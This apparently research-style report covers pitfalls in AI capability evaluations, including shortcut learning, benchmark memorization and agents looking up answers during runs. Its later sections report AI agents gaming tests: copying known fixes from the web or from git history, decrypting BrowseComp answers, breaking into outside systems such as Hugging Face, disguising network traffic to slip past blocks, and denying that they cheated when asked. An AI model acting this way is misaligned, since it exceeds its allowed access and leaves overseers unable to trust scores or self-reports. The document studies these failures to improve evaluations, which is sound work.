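A model that used Newton's law of gravity to predict orbits should need little further training to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues trained an orbit-predicting model further on examples of true forces, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance at all. The same search found Newton's law all five times for a comparison system that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search did not cause the wrong formulas.

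They also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model got the planet's positions in five solar systems, with ten force values per system, and had to fill in the rest. Most results were poor, but the prompt did not say the values were forces. The test therefore shows only that the models did not recognize where to apply the law, which they may well have known.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the original failure to how the model received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code, so the starting codes for neighboring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. The trained model had learned only roughly which positions were close together, and it could not calculate gravity without accurate distances.

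Liu and colleagues trained new models on exact coordinates and simpler orbits, varying how many past positions each model could use. They then tested how well they could read different quantities from each model's internal activity. In a model that used 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, they could read the force (about 0.999) better than the ellipse (about 0.9). The first model seems to fit an ellipse to the path and continue it, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton, while the second seems to calculate a force.

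The ellipse method made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. An evaluator who treated Newton's law as a necessary sub-skill would have given the better predictor a lower score. But these are Liu and colleagues' own models, so the result does not show which method the original model used.

Vafa and colleagues found a clearer case in the board game Othello. They trained models on lists of moves, and the models then almost always chose legal moves. The researchers then trained models further to output the whole board. These boards often contained mistakes, but the same moves were frequently legal as on the real board. The models seem to have played legally without an apparently obvious sub-skill, knowing where all the pieces are.

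### Telling a fragile pattern from a working method

BERT's word-overlap rule fails when the sentences change, so a test full of sentences that fit the rule overstates what BERT can do. The ellipse method still works on new orbits, so a model's failure to use Newton's law does not show that it cannot predict them. An inability claim depends on whether the model's method works under the conditions of the target task, regardless of how human the method looks.

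The same method can work for one target and fail for another. An ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will be, but a spacecraft leaves its ellipse when it fires its engine. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that got very high scores in an Atari pinball game without using the flippers, by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over a scoring switch. The trick would soon have failed on a physical machine, which shuts off play when someone shakes it too hard.

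In an invented example closer to dangerous capabilities, a model scores well on a multiple-choice virology test because the right option is usually the longest. Someone planning an attack has no list of options to choose from, so the score gives little reason for concern. Another model finds vulnerabilities by spotting code that resembles bugs programmers have fixed elsewhere, without working out how the program uses memory. Real software contains many such bugs, so an attacker could use what the model finds, and dismissing it as a pattern matcher would be a false rule-out.

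If evaluators suspect a particular pattern, they can write counterexamples, where following the pattern gives the wrong answer, and score these separately. A score well below chance is especially informative, because a model that lacked the skill would get about half of the HANS pairs right, while one that scores 4% must be following a rule.

Shifted data, such as X-rays from a new hospital, can also expose patterns that nobody has thought of, but only if those patterns stop predicting the right answer. In the star and moon pictures, moving the objects makes the location rule fail but would not affect a network that counts white pixels. A model may also score lower on new data because the data is harder. McCoy and colleagues checked for this by giving HANS to people, who scored 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. But people did about equally well whether the right answer was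 yes or no, while BERT failed almost only when it was no, a difference that difficulty alone does not explain.

Removing a suspected cue works best when evaluators can compare two models. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of the horse pictures, the neural network's results stayed steady, which showed that the edited pictures were still recognizable. Evaluators can also keep the suspected cue and remove everything a person would need to answer. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models did far better than chance on inference tests when they saw only the second sentence. For a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can show the model the options without the question. If it still scores well above chance, either the options give away the answers or the model has memorized the items.

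Tracing the computation can reveal patterns that nobody suspected. Lapuschkin and colleagues' neural network had ignored the source tag, but when they grouped its heatmaps, they found that it recognized airplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the pictures. They had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by hand.

Tracing is harder for language models. Lindsey and colleagues get a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they trace a simplified copy of the model, so they have to confirm each finding on the model itself. In one example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento.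 The model could still do the reasoning even though it had a shortcut, so finding a shortcut in a trace does not prove that the model depends on it.

Even a complete trace would not show how often a method works. For two-digit addition, an evaluator could measure this by testing the model on all 8,100 pairs of numbers from 10 to 99, without knowing the method. Nobody can list every network that an attacker might try to break into, so evaluators have to choose a sample and give reasons to think it resembles the real targets.

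## Checking whether the solution was memorized in training

A model can also pass a test because its training data contained the answers. How much this matters depends on what the model remembers. For example, one student might memorize that the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 are 2 and 3, while another memorizes the quadratic formula. If the teacher changes the 6 to a 4, the student who knows the formula can still find the solutions, 1 and 4, but the other will probably answer 2 and 3 again.

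Language models sometimes recite a memorized solution instead of reasoning through the problem. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested leading models of the time on Chinese versions of classic problems with one condition subtly changed. Performance fell, sometimes by more than 50%, and extra instructions and worked examples did not fix the problem.

### How test problems get into training data

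The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, such as the web framework Django. The model gets a description of the bug and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. For every bug, the project's programmers had already published a working fix, called the *gold patch*.

Gold patches can enter a model's training data through the project's own code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He et al., 2026) explains that people assembling training data usually copy recent versions of a project, which still contain the old fixes. It found all 12 projects and 78.9% of the gold patches in The Stack v2, a public collection of code that ends in September 2023. Training on this code exposes a model to the corrected lines, but not necessarily to the matching bug reports. Release notes and online discussions can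 supply the rest, and people also post whole benchmarks online with their solutions.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers remove unclear or unfair problems from a larger set. In February 2026, it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

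The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems. That is about 16% of the full test, but the overall share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

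In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required a detail that a correct fix did not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out.

A model that passes tests requiring details the task description doesn't explicitly ask for has probably seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

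OpenAI then looked for memorized answers directly. It gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for each problem and had it prompt three other models over 15 turns, adjusting its approach between turns. One judge model rated how much new information about the problem each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strongest cases. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem's description and the exact corrected line when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 was given a short hint about missing usernames and reproduced the fix, including a condition about missing passwords that the hint did not mention.

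The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence that the solution was memorized. The model quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the fix had deleted those lines, so any older copy of the project contains them and a model can read them during the test. OpenAI also published examples rather than a rate. Its account shows that all three models had seen some of the problems or solutions, but not how many they had seen or how much this raised their scores.

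When the claim is that a model can't do something, the faulty tests are a bigger problem than the memorized answers. A test that rejects correct work gives reason to doubt a failure. Contamination gives little, because it tends to raise scores. An excellent programmer might also have failed about 82 of the 138 problems, so it would have been a mistake to treat all 138 as beyond o3's ability.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

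Eight months before OpenAI's announcement, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested ten models for signs of memorization. Each model received only a project's name and the bug description, with no code or list of files, and had to say which file needed changing. o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. On 245 problems from seven other popular Python projects, the paper's summary gives a top score of 53%, although its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.

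Some bug descriptions mention the file, including 27% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Without these cases, o3 scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the other projects.

A programmer who had worked on Django for years could often name the right file too, so a high score does not prove that a model memorized the bugs. Newer bugs from the same 12 projects are a better test, because knowing the projects would help with old and new bugs alike. On these, o3 scored 59%, 17 points below its score on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that it remembered some of the specific older bugs. Clearer descriptions may explain part of the drop, since OpenAI selected the Verified problems partly for clarity, and a clear description makes the file easier to guess.

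### Completing a solution from its opening

Evaluators can check for exact recall by giving a model the first part of a problem or solution and comparing its continuation with the original. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems. Given only the opening words of one problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer of 7.

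When a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was given only the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Meta's Llama3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model reproduced none exactly and answered 2% correctly.

Liang and colleagues used the same method for SWE-bench Verified, showing models the code that came just before each change in the gold patch. Models reproduced at least one change word for word in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of problems. Some of these matches may be guesses, because many fixes change only a line or two.

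A poor result does not rule out memorization either, because a model may remember the idea behind a fix but write it differently, or recall it only in response to certain prompts. In *BenchChecker*, Wu and colleagues therefore look for problems that a model could have memorized. To test whether the model trained on a project, they first give it fragments of the project's code and count how often it supplies the rare words that come next. They then check whether the gold patch was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

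Removing the flagged problems left 174 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified for most of the ten highest-scoring systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, and the others lost up to 11.8% of their original scores. On bugs that would take a person one to four hours, every system lost a fifth or more of its score, but at most 25 of those bugs remained. The remaining problems may also differ in difficulty from the removed ones, since they tend to involve code that programmers later removed or rewrote. For the best system using each model, the overall loss shrank from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025, so memorization seems to explain less of the newer models' scores.

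### Comparing problems from before and after the cutoff

A model cannot have memorized a solution that nobody published until after its training cutoff. Evaluators can therefore compare its scores on older and newer problems, as long as they allow for differences in difficulty. In this example with invented numbers, a second model has a cutoff earlier than both sets of problems:

| | 200 problems from before the tested model's cutoff | 200 problems from after it | Difference |
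|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 140 solved (70%) | 90 solved (45%) | 25 points |
| Older model | 100 solved (50%) | 80 solved (40%) | 10 points |

The older model cannot have memorized either set, so its 10-point drop suggests the newer problems are harder. Subtracting those 10 points from the tested model's 25-point drop leaves 15 points that may come from memorization. With 200 problems in each set, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the true effect could be from about 2 to 28 points. With 30 problems in each set, the margin would be about 35 points and the comparison would show almost nothing.

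The subtraction also assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which may not be true. Developers do not always publish a cutoff date, and new problems can contain old material. When *BenchChecker* wrongly flagged a newer project as part of a model's training data, it was usually because the project had copied code from older ones. Still, the table's best estimate of how well the tested model handles bugs that nobody has fixed before is 45%, however much of the drop comes from memorization.

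### Changing names and numbers

Evaluators can also change a problem's details while keeping its solution method the same. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the names and numbers in 100 grade-school mathematics questions with variables and generated 50 versions of each. All 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. They suggested that some of the original questions might have been in the training data. When they added an irrelevant clause to the questions, scores fell by up to 65%, and they concluded that the models were imitating reasoning from their training data.

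Later work has weakened both results. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which explained some of the significant drops. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 rerun that included Claude Opus 4.6, found that the added clause had a far smaller effect after the removal of questions in which it might reasonably have mattered.

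In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the questions included distracting material. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) found that every newer model it tested still lost a little accuracy on GSM-Symbolic. The 2024 result is therefore poor evidence that current models can't reason.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to SWE-bench Verified. They renamed files and functions, reordered and rewrote some of the code, and reworded the bug descriptions, without changing what the programs did. Four models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming had the largest effect, while rewording the descriptions had little or no effect. On one Django problem, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to submit the same fix.

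The model might have solved fewer problems because the new names made the code harder to follow. To check, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to 110 problems that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and it solved 17.3% of them both with and without the changes. This is only weak evidence that memorization or familiarity caused the drop on SWE-bench Verified, because losing about a quarter of its successes, as the model did there, would have meant solving only four or five fewer of the newer problems.

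These tests cannot distinguish memory of a particular bug from broad familiarity with a project. They can also miss cases where a model recalls the general form of a solution, since that form still works after the names change.

### Writing new private tests

The most direct protection against memorization is to write new problems and keep them private. OpenAI advises anyone who publishes a test to protect it with a password and include a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters that developers can use to find copies and exclude them from training data. A private problem may still closely resemble a published one if its author unknowingly reused a familiar idea.

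A newer benchmark can also be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, partly because no model had reproduced a complete gold patch from it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of the benchmark's 731 public problems. An automated process with a final human check identified 200 as broken, and human reviewers identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests rejected correct fixes, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. Fewer outsiders can find such faults in a private benchmark, so anyone who uses one to claim that a model can't do something needs evidence that independent experts can pass it.

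### When recalling a published method is enough

A student who has memorized the quadratic formula can solve quadratic equations even if they can't derive the formula. Similarly, a model that can recite a published harmful method doesn't need to be able to work it out. Suppose 85% of models that can supply the method fail a test of deriving it, and so do 90% of models that can't supply it. If evaluators start with a 30% probability that a model can supply the method, a failed test lowers that probability only to about 29%.

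Tests designed to prevent recall can lead evaluators to underestimate how well a model handles familiar problems. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified with the original code and 35.6% after all of Chen and colleagues' changes to prevent recall. The lower figure may better predict performance on unfamiliar software, but a person who wants help with a known bug in Django will use the real names, which may help the model recall the fix. When evaluators test whether a model can carry out a published method, they should leave the familiar details in place and try several ways of getting the model to recall it.

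A model that recalls a method may still fail to apply it. In *BenchChecker*, Wu and colleagues examined 30 bugs that the top ten systems consistently failed to fix, even though the gold patches had probably been in the training data. In 16 cases, the models looked for the bug in the wrong part of the code. A model that can recite a harmful method might have a similar weakness, but evaluators would have to test it on carrying out the method, rather than deriving it, before claiming that it cannot help someone do so.

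If anyone can find a published method without the model, a developer may have a good argument that the model adds little risk, but this does not show that the model lacks the capability.

Memorized solutions help less if the threat requires something new, such as finding a flaw in software a company wrote last month. Failures on private problems, or on problems from after the training cutoff, are then stronger evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability, if the tests are sound. They are still not conclusive, because a new flaw may resemble an old one closely enough for a memorized method to work, and an agent with web access can look up what people have published since the cutoff.

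## Checking whether the agent looked up the answer during the run

An agent that never saw a solution in training may still find one during the run, because the tools it uses to install software or read documentation can often reach the published answer too. Checks for memorized solutions do not catch this, because even a fix published after the model's training cutoff may be on the web.

Agents can sometimes look up the answer because evaluators often build tests, such as SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, from problems that people have already solved. These problems are realistic, and evaluators can use the known solutions to grade the agent's answers. Cybench's 40 hacking exercises also come from past capture-the-flag competitions, and people have posted walkthroughs for many of the exercises.

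### Where an agent can find the answer

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, searched its own records for cases where agents had looked up answers. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents found walkthroughs for hacking exercises on the public web. On coding problems, OpenAI's o3 sometimes read the source code of a newer version of the software it was supposed to fix, either on the code-hosting site GitHub or by installing the latest release.

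The agent may also find the answer in the project's own history. Most programmers keep their code in Git, a system that stores every saved version of a project. To build a test, evaluators usually copy the whole project and rewind it to the version just before the fix. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains that the later versions stay in storage until a separate clean-up removes them, so the folder the agent receives may still contain the fix.

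Evaluators also leave answers in the test environment by mistake. CAISI found that agents had read the solution to one Cybench exercise in a configuration file.

Searching the history is often a sensible way to work. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair bluemonday, a program that removes dangerous code from web content. The bug description hinted that a change had broken something that used to work, so the agent searched the history for the issue number and found the original fix with a single query. A developer with the same job would have done the same. The paper attributes the problem to the design of the test and warns that if only the web or only the history is blocked, an agent can still find the fix through the other.

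### How many looked-up answers the model could have worked out

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured how much lookup raised scores on SWE-bench Pro. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. A second AI agent read each problem and the full record of the run, without seeing whether the run had passed, and judged whether Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of the runs, Opus 4.8 found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's history. It retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed.

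Sometimes the agent could tell from the test environment that a fix existed. One problem in a related benchmark was based on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq already on the machine, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem, and it started looking for the solution.

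Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history removed and network access blocked, except for downloads from approved software registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Problems where the model retrieved the fix accounted for 0.63 × 87.1 = 54.9 points of the first score. If the model could not have solved any of those problems itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%. The score fell by only 14.1 points, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of them (40.8 of the 54.9 points) without looking up the answer.

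The three-quarters estimate compares two separate sets of runs and assumes that only the looked-up problems changed from pass to fail. But a model does not solve exactly the same problems each time. The lowest estimate of the model's own ability assumes that, in the second set, it again solved every problem it had first solved without lookup (32.2 points) and also solved every problem it had first failed (12.9 points). That would still leave 73.0 − 32.2 − 12.9 = 27.9 points from problems where it had first looked up the answer, or about half of the 54.9 points.

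Some of the remaining successes may come from fixes the model memorized in training, which closing the network does not prevent. The 14.1-point loss may also include problems where the agent would have used the web legitimately, for example to read documentation. Cursor has a commercial interest in how people read these benchmarks because it sells coding tools and has its own model, Composer 2.5. However, Composer 2.5 had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

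Counting individual problems gives a similar result. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 problems it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of them (68%). The paper also cites a separate repair of the benchmark. After the leaks were blocked in that repair, one model failed 186 problems it had previously passed and passed only 15 it had previously failed. Random variation between runs can explain some of the 186 new failures, but probably not most.

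Other researchers removed only the later history. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores in the public SWE-bench Pro environments with their scores in cleaned ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by less, and the other models' scores hardly changed. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) made the same change to 300 problems from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. None of the eight models scored higher afterwards, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell the most, by 8.0 points.

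These results do not fully agree with Cursor's. Jain reports that Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro, even though Cursor blocked the web as well as the history. The prompts may explain the difference. Cursor saw more lookup attempts when its prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. In their harness, Gupta and colleagues push Claude models to make many tool calls, with targets such as 50 or more, and they found a larger effect when they told models to inspect the history. A model's dependence on lookup in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

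Closing the routes can also change which model looks more capable. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% in Cursor's standard setup, but lost by 71.6% to 76.1% in the stricter one.

Claude Opus 5, a newer model, needed to look up answers much less. Dan and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Pro after repairing or removing 480 of the 731 problems, which left 642. It contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs when the network was open, and it solved 99.4% of the problems when the network was closed. It may have remembered some of the fixes, since they were all public before its release.

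### Telling the model not to look

An easier approach is to leave the network open and tell the model not to use it to find the answer. The security company Dreadnode tested this in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). It gave 22 models the same 23 medium-difficulty exercises from Cybench under three prompts, with web search available each time. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the model to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to search for the solution or read it from the test's own files. The severe prompt listed the prohibited actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure, even with the right answer.

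At baseline, 78 of 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating as the researchers defined it, and 21 of the 22 models attempted it at least once. Nearly all the cheating involved web search. The table gives the results for five of the models. A clean pass is one with no sign of cheating.

| Model | Baseline prompt | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 passes, 8 clean | 20 passes, 20 clean | 14 passes, 14 clean |
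| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 passes, 3 clean | 11 passes, 10 clean | 10 passes, 10 clean |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 passes, 2 clean | 11 passes, 9 clean | 8 passes, 7 clean |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 passes, 15 clean | 17 passes, 17 clean | 16 passes, 16 clean |
| Grok 4.20 | 5 passes, 2 clean | no valid run | 4 passes, 1 clean |

An evaluator who saw only the baseline runs might count Opus 4.8's 11 cheated passes as failures and report that the model can solve 8 of the 23 exercises, or 35%. With one added instruction, it solved 20 of them, or 87%, without cheating. An evaluator who took the cheated passes as proof that the model lacked the skill would have wrongly ruled it out.

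Each model attempted each exercise only once under each prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four exercises by chance. Opus 4.8 gained 12 clean passes, well above that, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each gained seven. Most of the other models gained four or fewer, which could be due to chance.

The severe prompt reduced Opus 4.8's clean passes from 20 to 14, which is also a larger drop than chance would usually produce. The threat of automatic failure may have made the model avoid some legitimate steps too. An evaluator who wants to know the model's limits should try more than one wording, because the strictest warning may not give the most accurate score.

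Evaluators cannot assume that every model would have succeeded without cheating. Grok 4.20 had two clean passes at baseline and one under the severe prompt, where its other three passes still involved cheating. These results are little evidence that it could solve the other exercises by itself.

The researchers counted a web search as cheating if it was clearly meant to find the solution, for example because it named the competition, even if it found nothing useful. Some of Opus 4.8's 11 passes counted as cheating may therefore have been honest solutions after a failed search. Passes not counted as cheating may not all be honest problem-solving either, because the exercises date from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and a model could have memorized the walkthroughs.

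### Why audits report such different rates

CAISI's rates were much lower. Its reviewers found that agents had successfully looked up the solution in 0.3% of Cybench runs, with three cases for GPT-5 and one for o3. They found the same in 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified runs, with two cases for o3 across 498 problems.

Part of the difference arises because Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passing runs, while CAISI's figures are shares of all runs. Dreadnode's 78 cases are 15.4% of its 506 baseline runs, which is still about fifty times CAISI's rate.

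The two studies also counted different things. CAISI counted a case only if the lookup had led to a successful solution and a person had confirmed it, and presents its figures as lower bounds. Dreadnode's count included searches that may have found nothing. Most of the models in CAISI's records were older, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no successful lookups on Cybench. Dreadnode's agents had a dedicated search tool, while the agents CAISI describes reached the web through general programming tools. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes.

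In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it tested attempted to cheat in its hacking tests at least some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal by an unintended route. This includes searching for solutions online and attacking systems outside the exercise. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models, which ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

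These are rates of attempts, and AISI's automated monitor may have missed some. AISI's capability scores are not necessarily too high by the same amount, because staff read the records by hand before publishing the scores, and AISI knows of no successful cheating that remains in them.

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often. In Cursor's data, the Claude models fit this pattern, but the gaps for GPT models were generally smaller and did not grow in the same way. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relationship between capability and cheating. AISI thinks training strongly influences whether a model cheats. An evaluator therefore cannot judge from a model's capability alone whether it looked up the answer.

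Asking the model whether it cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat when asked, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Reading the reasoning that models write as they work is not enough either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classified as cheating.

### Lookup on the hardest problems

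There is some evidence that models look up answers more often on hard problems than on easy ones. If they do, evaluators can't simply set those runs aside and score the rest. Gui tested eight models on 20 problems from three large software projects, including the Linux operating system. The environment contained no answer to find, because the agents had no network access and Gui had removed the later versions from the history. Each model attempted each problem three times.

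Nearly every model searched for the fix anyway. Models usually made an honest attempt first and started searching when they got stuck, beginning with the project's history and then moving to the rest of the machine. More models tended to search when the problem was harder. No model searched on two of the easier problems, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label to an image format.

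In one run, a model called GLM-5.3-flash had to fix part of a video decoder. It recalled that a fix existed and tried to download it, then looked for it in the project's history. When both attempts failed, it worked out its own fix from the code.

Gui's evidence has some weaknesses. Gui measures difficulty by how much a problem's results varied between runs, so a problem that every model always failed would not count as hard. Gui also counts some searches of installed software as attempts to find the answer, although programmers often search installed software in ordinary work.

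Gui tested Claude Opus 4.8 separately as a baseline and found only one flagged behavior, which was probably legitimate work on a build issue. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but this result does not show that the model would behave the same way with open web access. The same model retrieved the fix in most of its successful runs for Cursor and attempted to cheat on 15 of Dreadnode's 23 exercises at baseline.

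Models have also gone much further than reading a public page. In one AISI exercise that a configuration mistake had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder describes this as an attempt to get a benchmark solution, while the evaluation group METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

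An agent can look up a test's answers even when they are encrypted. BrowseComp tests web search with 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes two questions on which Opus 4.6, after hundreds of failed searches, inferred that it might be taking a test. It identified BrowseComp, found a copy of the encrypted answers and decrypted them using publicly available information. Anthropic did not treat this as misconduct, because it had not restricted what the model could search for.

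On 16 other questions, Opus 4.6 tried the same approach and failed. In four cases, the model searched for the test instead of the answer and never gave a usable answer. A grader would record these as failures, but they don't show that the model was unable to answer the questions. An agent can run out of time or give up because it put its effort into looking for a leak. This could explain part of the improvement in Dreadnode's study, where the average share of exercises with a clean pass rose from 26.1% at baseline to 36.0% under the standard prompt.

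### Rescoring the runs

Once evaluators find that an agent has looked up an answer, they can mark the problem as failed or rerun it without the leak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 used both methods on BrowseComp. In one setup, several copies of the model worked together, and a review found 11 unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions. The model answered eight correctly, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%.

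In the single-agent setup, an improved review found three unintended solutions that the original review had missed. Anthropic marked these as wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

The difference is small here because so few questions were affected. It would have been much larger for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, where marking every retrieved fix as a failure would have given a score of about 32%, compared with 73.0% when Cursor reran the benchmark. Marking lookups as failures helps a company avoid overstating how useful its model is, but it is the wrong choice for a claim that the model can't do something, because it could understate what the model can do.

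Reviewing the transcripts can show which problems to run again. Dreadnode used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, but it tended to miss signs of cheating in transcripts with more than 100 messages. Dreadnode then added a program that searched for suspicious terms and commands, had the judge recheck cases where the two disagreed, and gave the remaining disagreements to a person.

### Closing the routes without causing new failures

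For a second run, evaluators have to remove the answer without removing tools the agent legitimately needs. Cursor replaced each project's history with a single saved version. Dan and colleagues let the agent contact only the server that runs the model, and switched off web tools that some harnesses operate from outside the test environment. In one run, a Gemini model disguised a download request as traffic to the permitted server, but the block stopped it.

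These restrictions can also cause failures. If a program needs a software library that the agent can no longer download, a capable agent could fail for a reason unrelated to fixing the bug. Cursor's list of approved registries was meant to prevent this, but a registry might also offer a newer release that contains the fix. Dan and colleagues revised some task descriptions to tell the agent that it had no network access, or which version of a library to use.

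The restricted run may also differ from the threat model. Someone attacking a company's network would normally have web access and could give it to the agent. If the agent fails without the web, evaluators learn little about what it could do with documentation, security research and published attack methods. Whether a pass that used such material shows the dangerous capability depends on whether the attacker could find the same material for the real target.

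Jain recommends avoiding this trade-off by building tests from private code. If the bug and its fix have never been public, evaluators can let the agent use the web and its other tools as it would in real work. They still have to remove the fix from the project's history and keep the hidden tests off the machine.

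## Testing with code execution in place of arithmetic and symbolic reasoning

An agent that can't look up an answer can still avoid some sub-skills by writing a program. Suppose it must calculate what €12,500 will grow to after 17 years at 3.4% interest a year. In text alone, it would have to multiply long decimals correctly. With a code tool, it writes `12500 * 1.034 ** 17`, an *interpreter* (a program that runs code) returns 22,067.81, and the agent copies the result into its answer.

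The interpreter supplies exact calculation, the skill that the man with the calculator lacked. The model still has to choose the right formula and numbers and recognize a wrong result. If it types 1.34 instead of 1.034, the interpreter will calculate just as exactly and return about €1.8 million. The model has to notice that no ordinary savings account pays that much.

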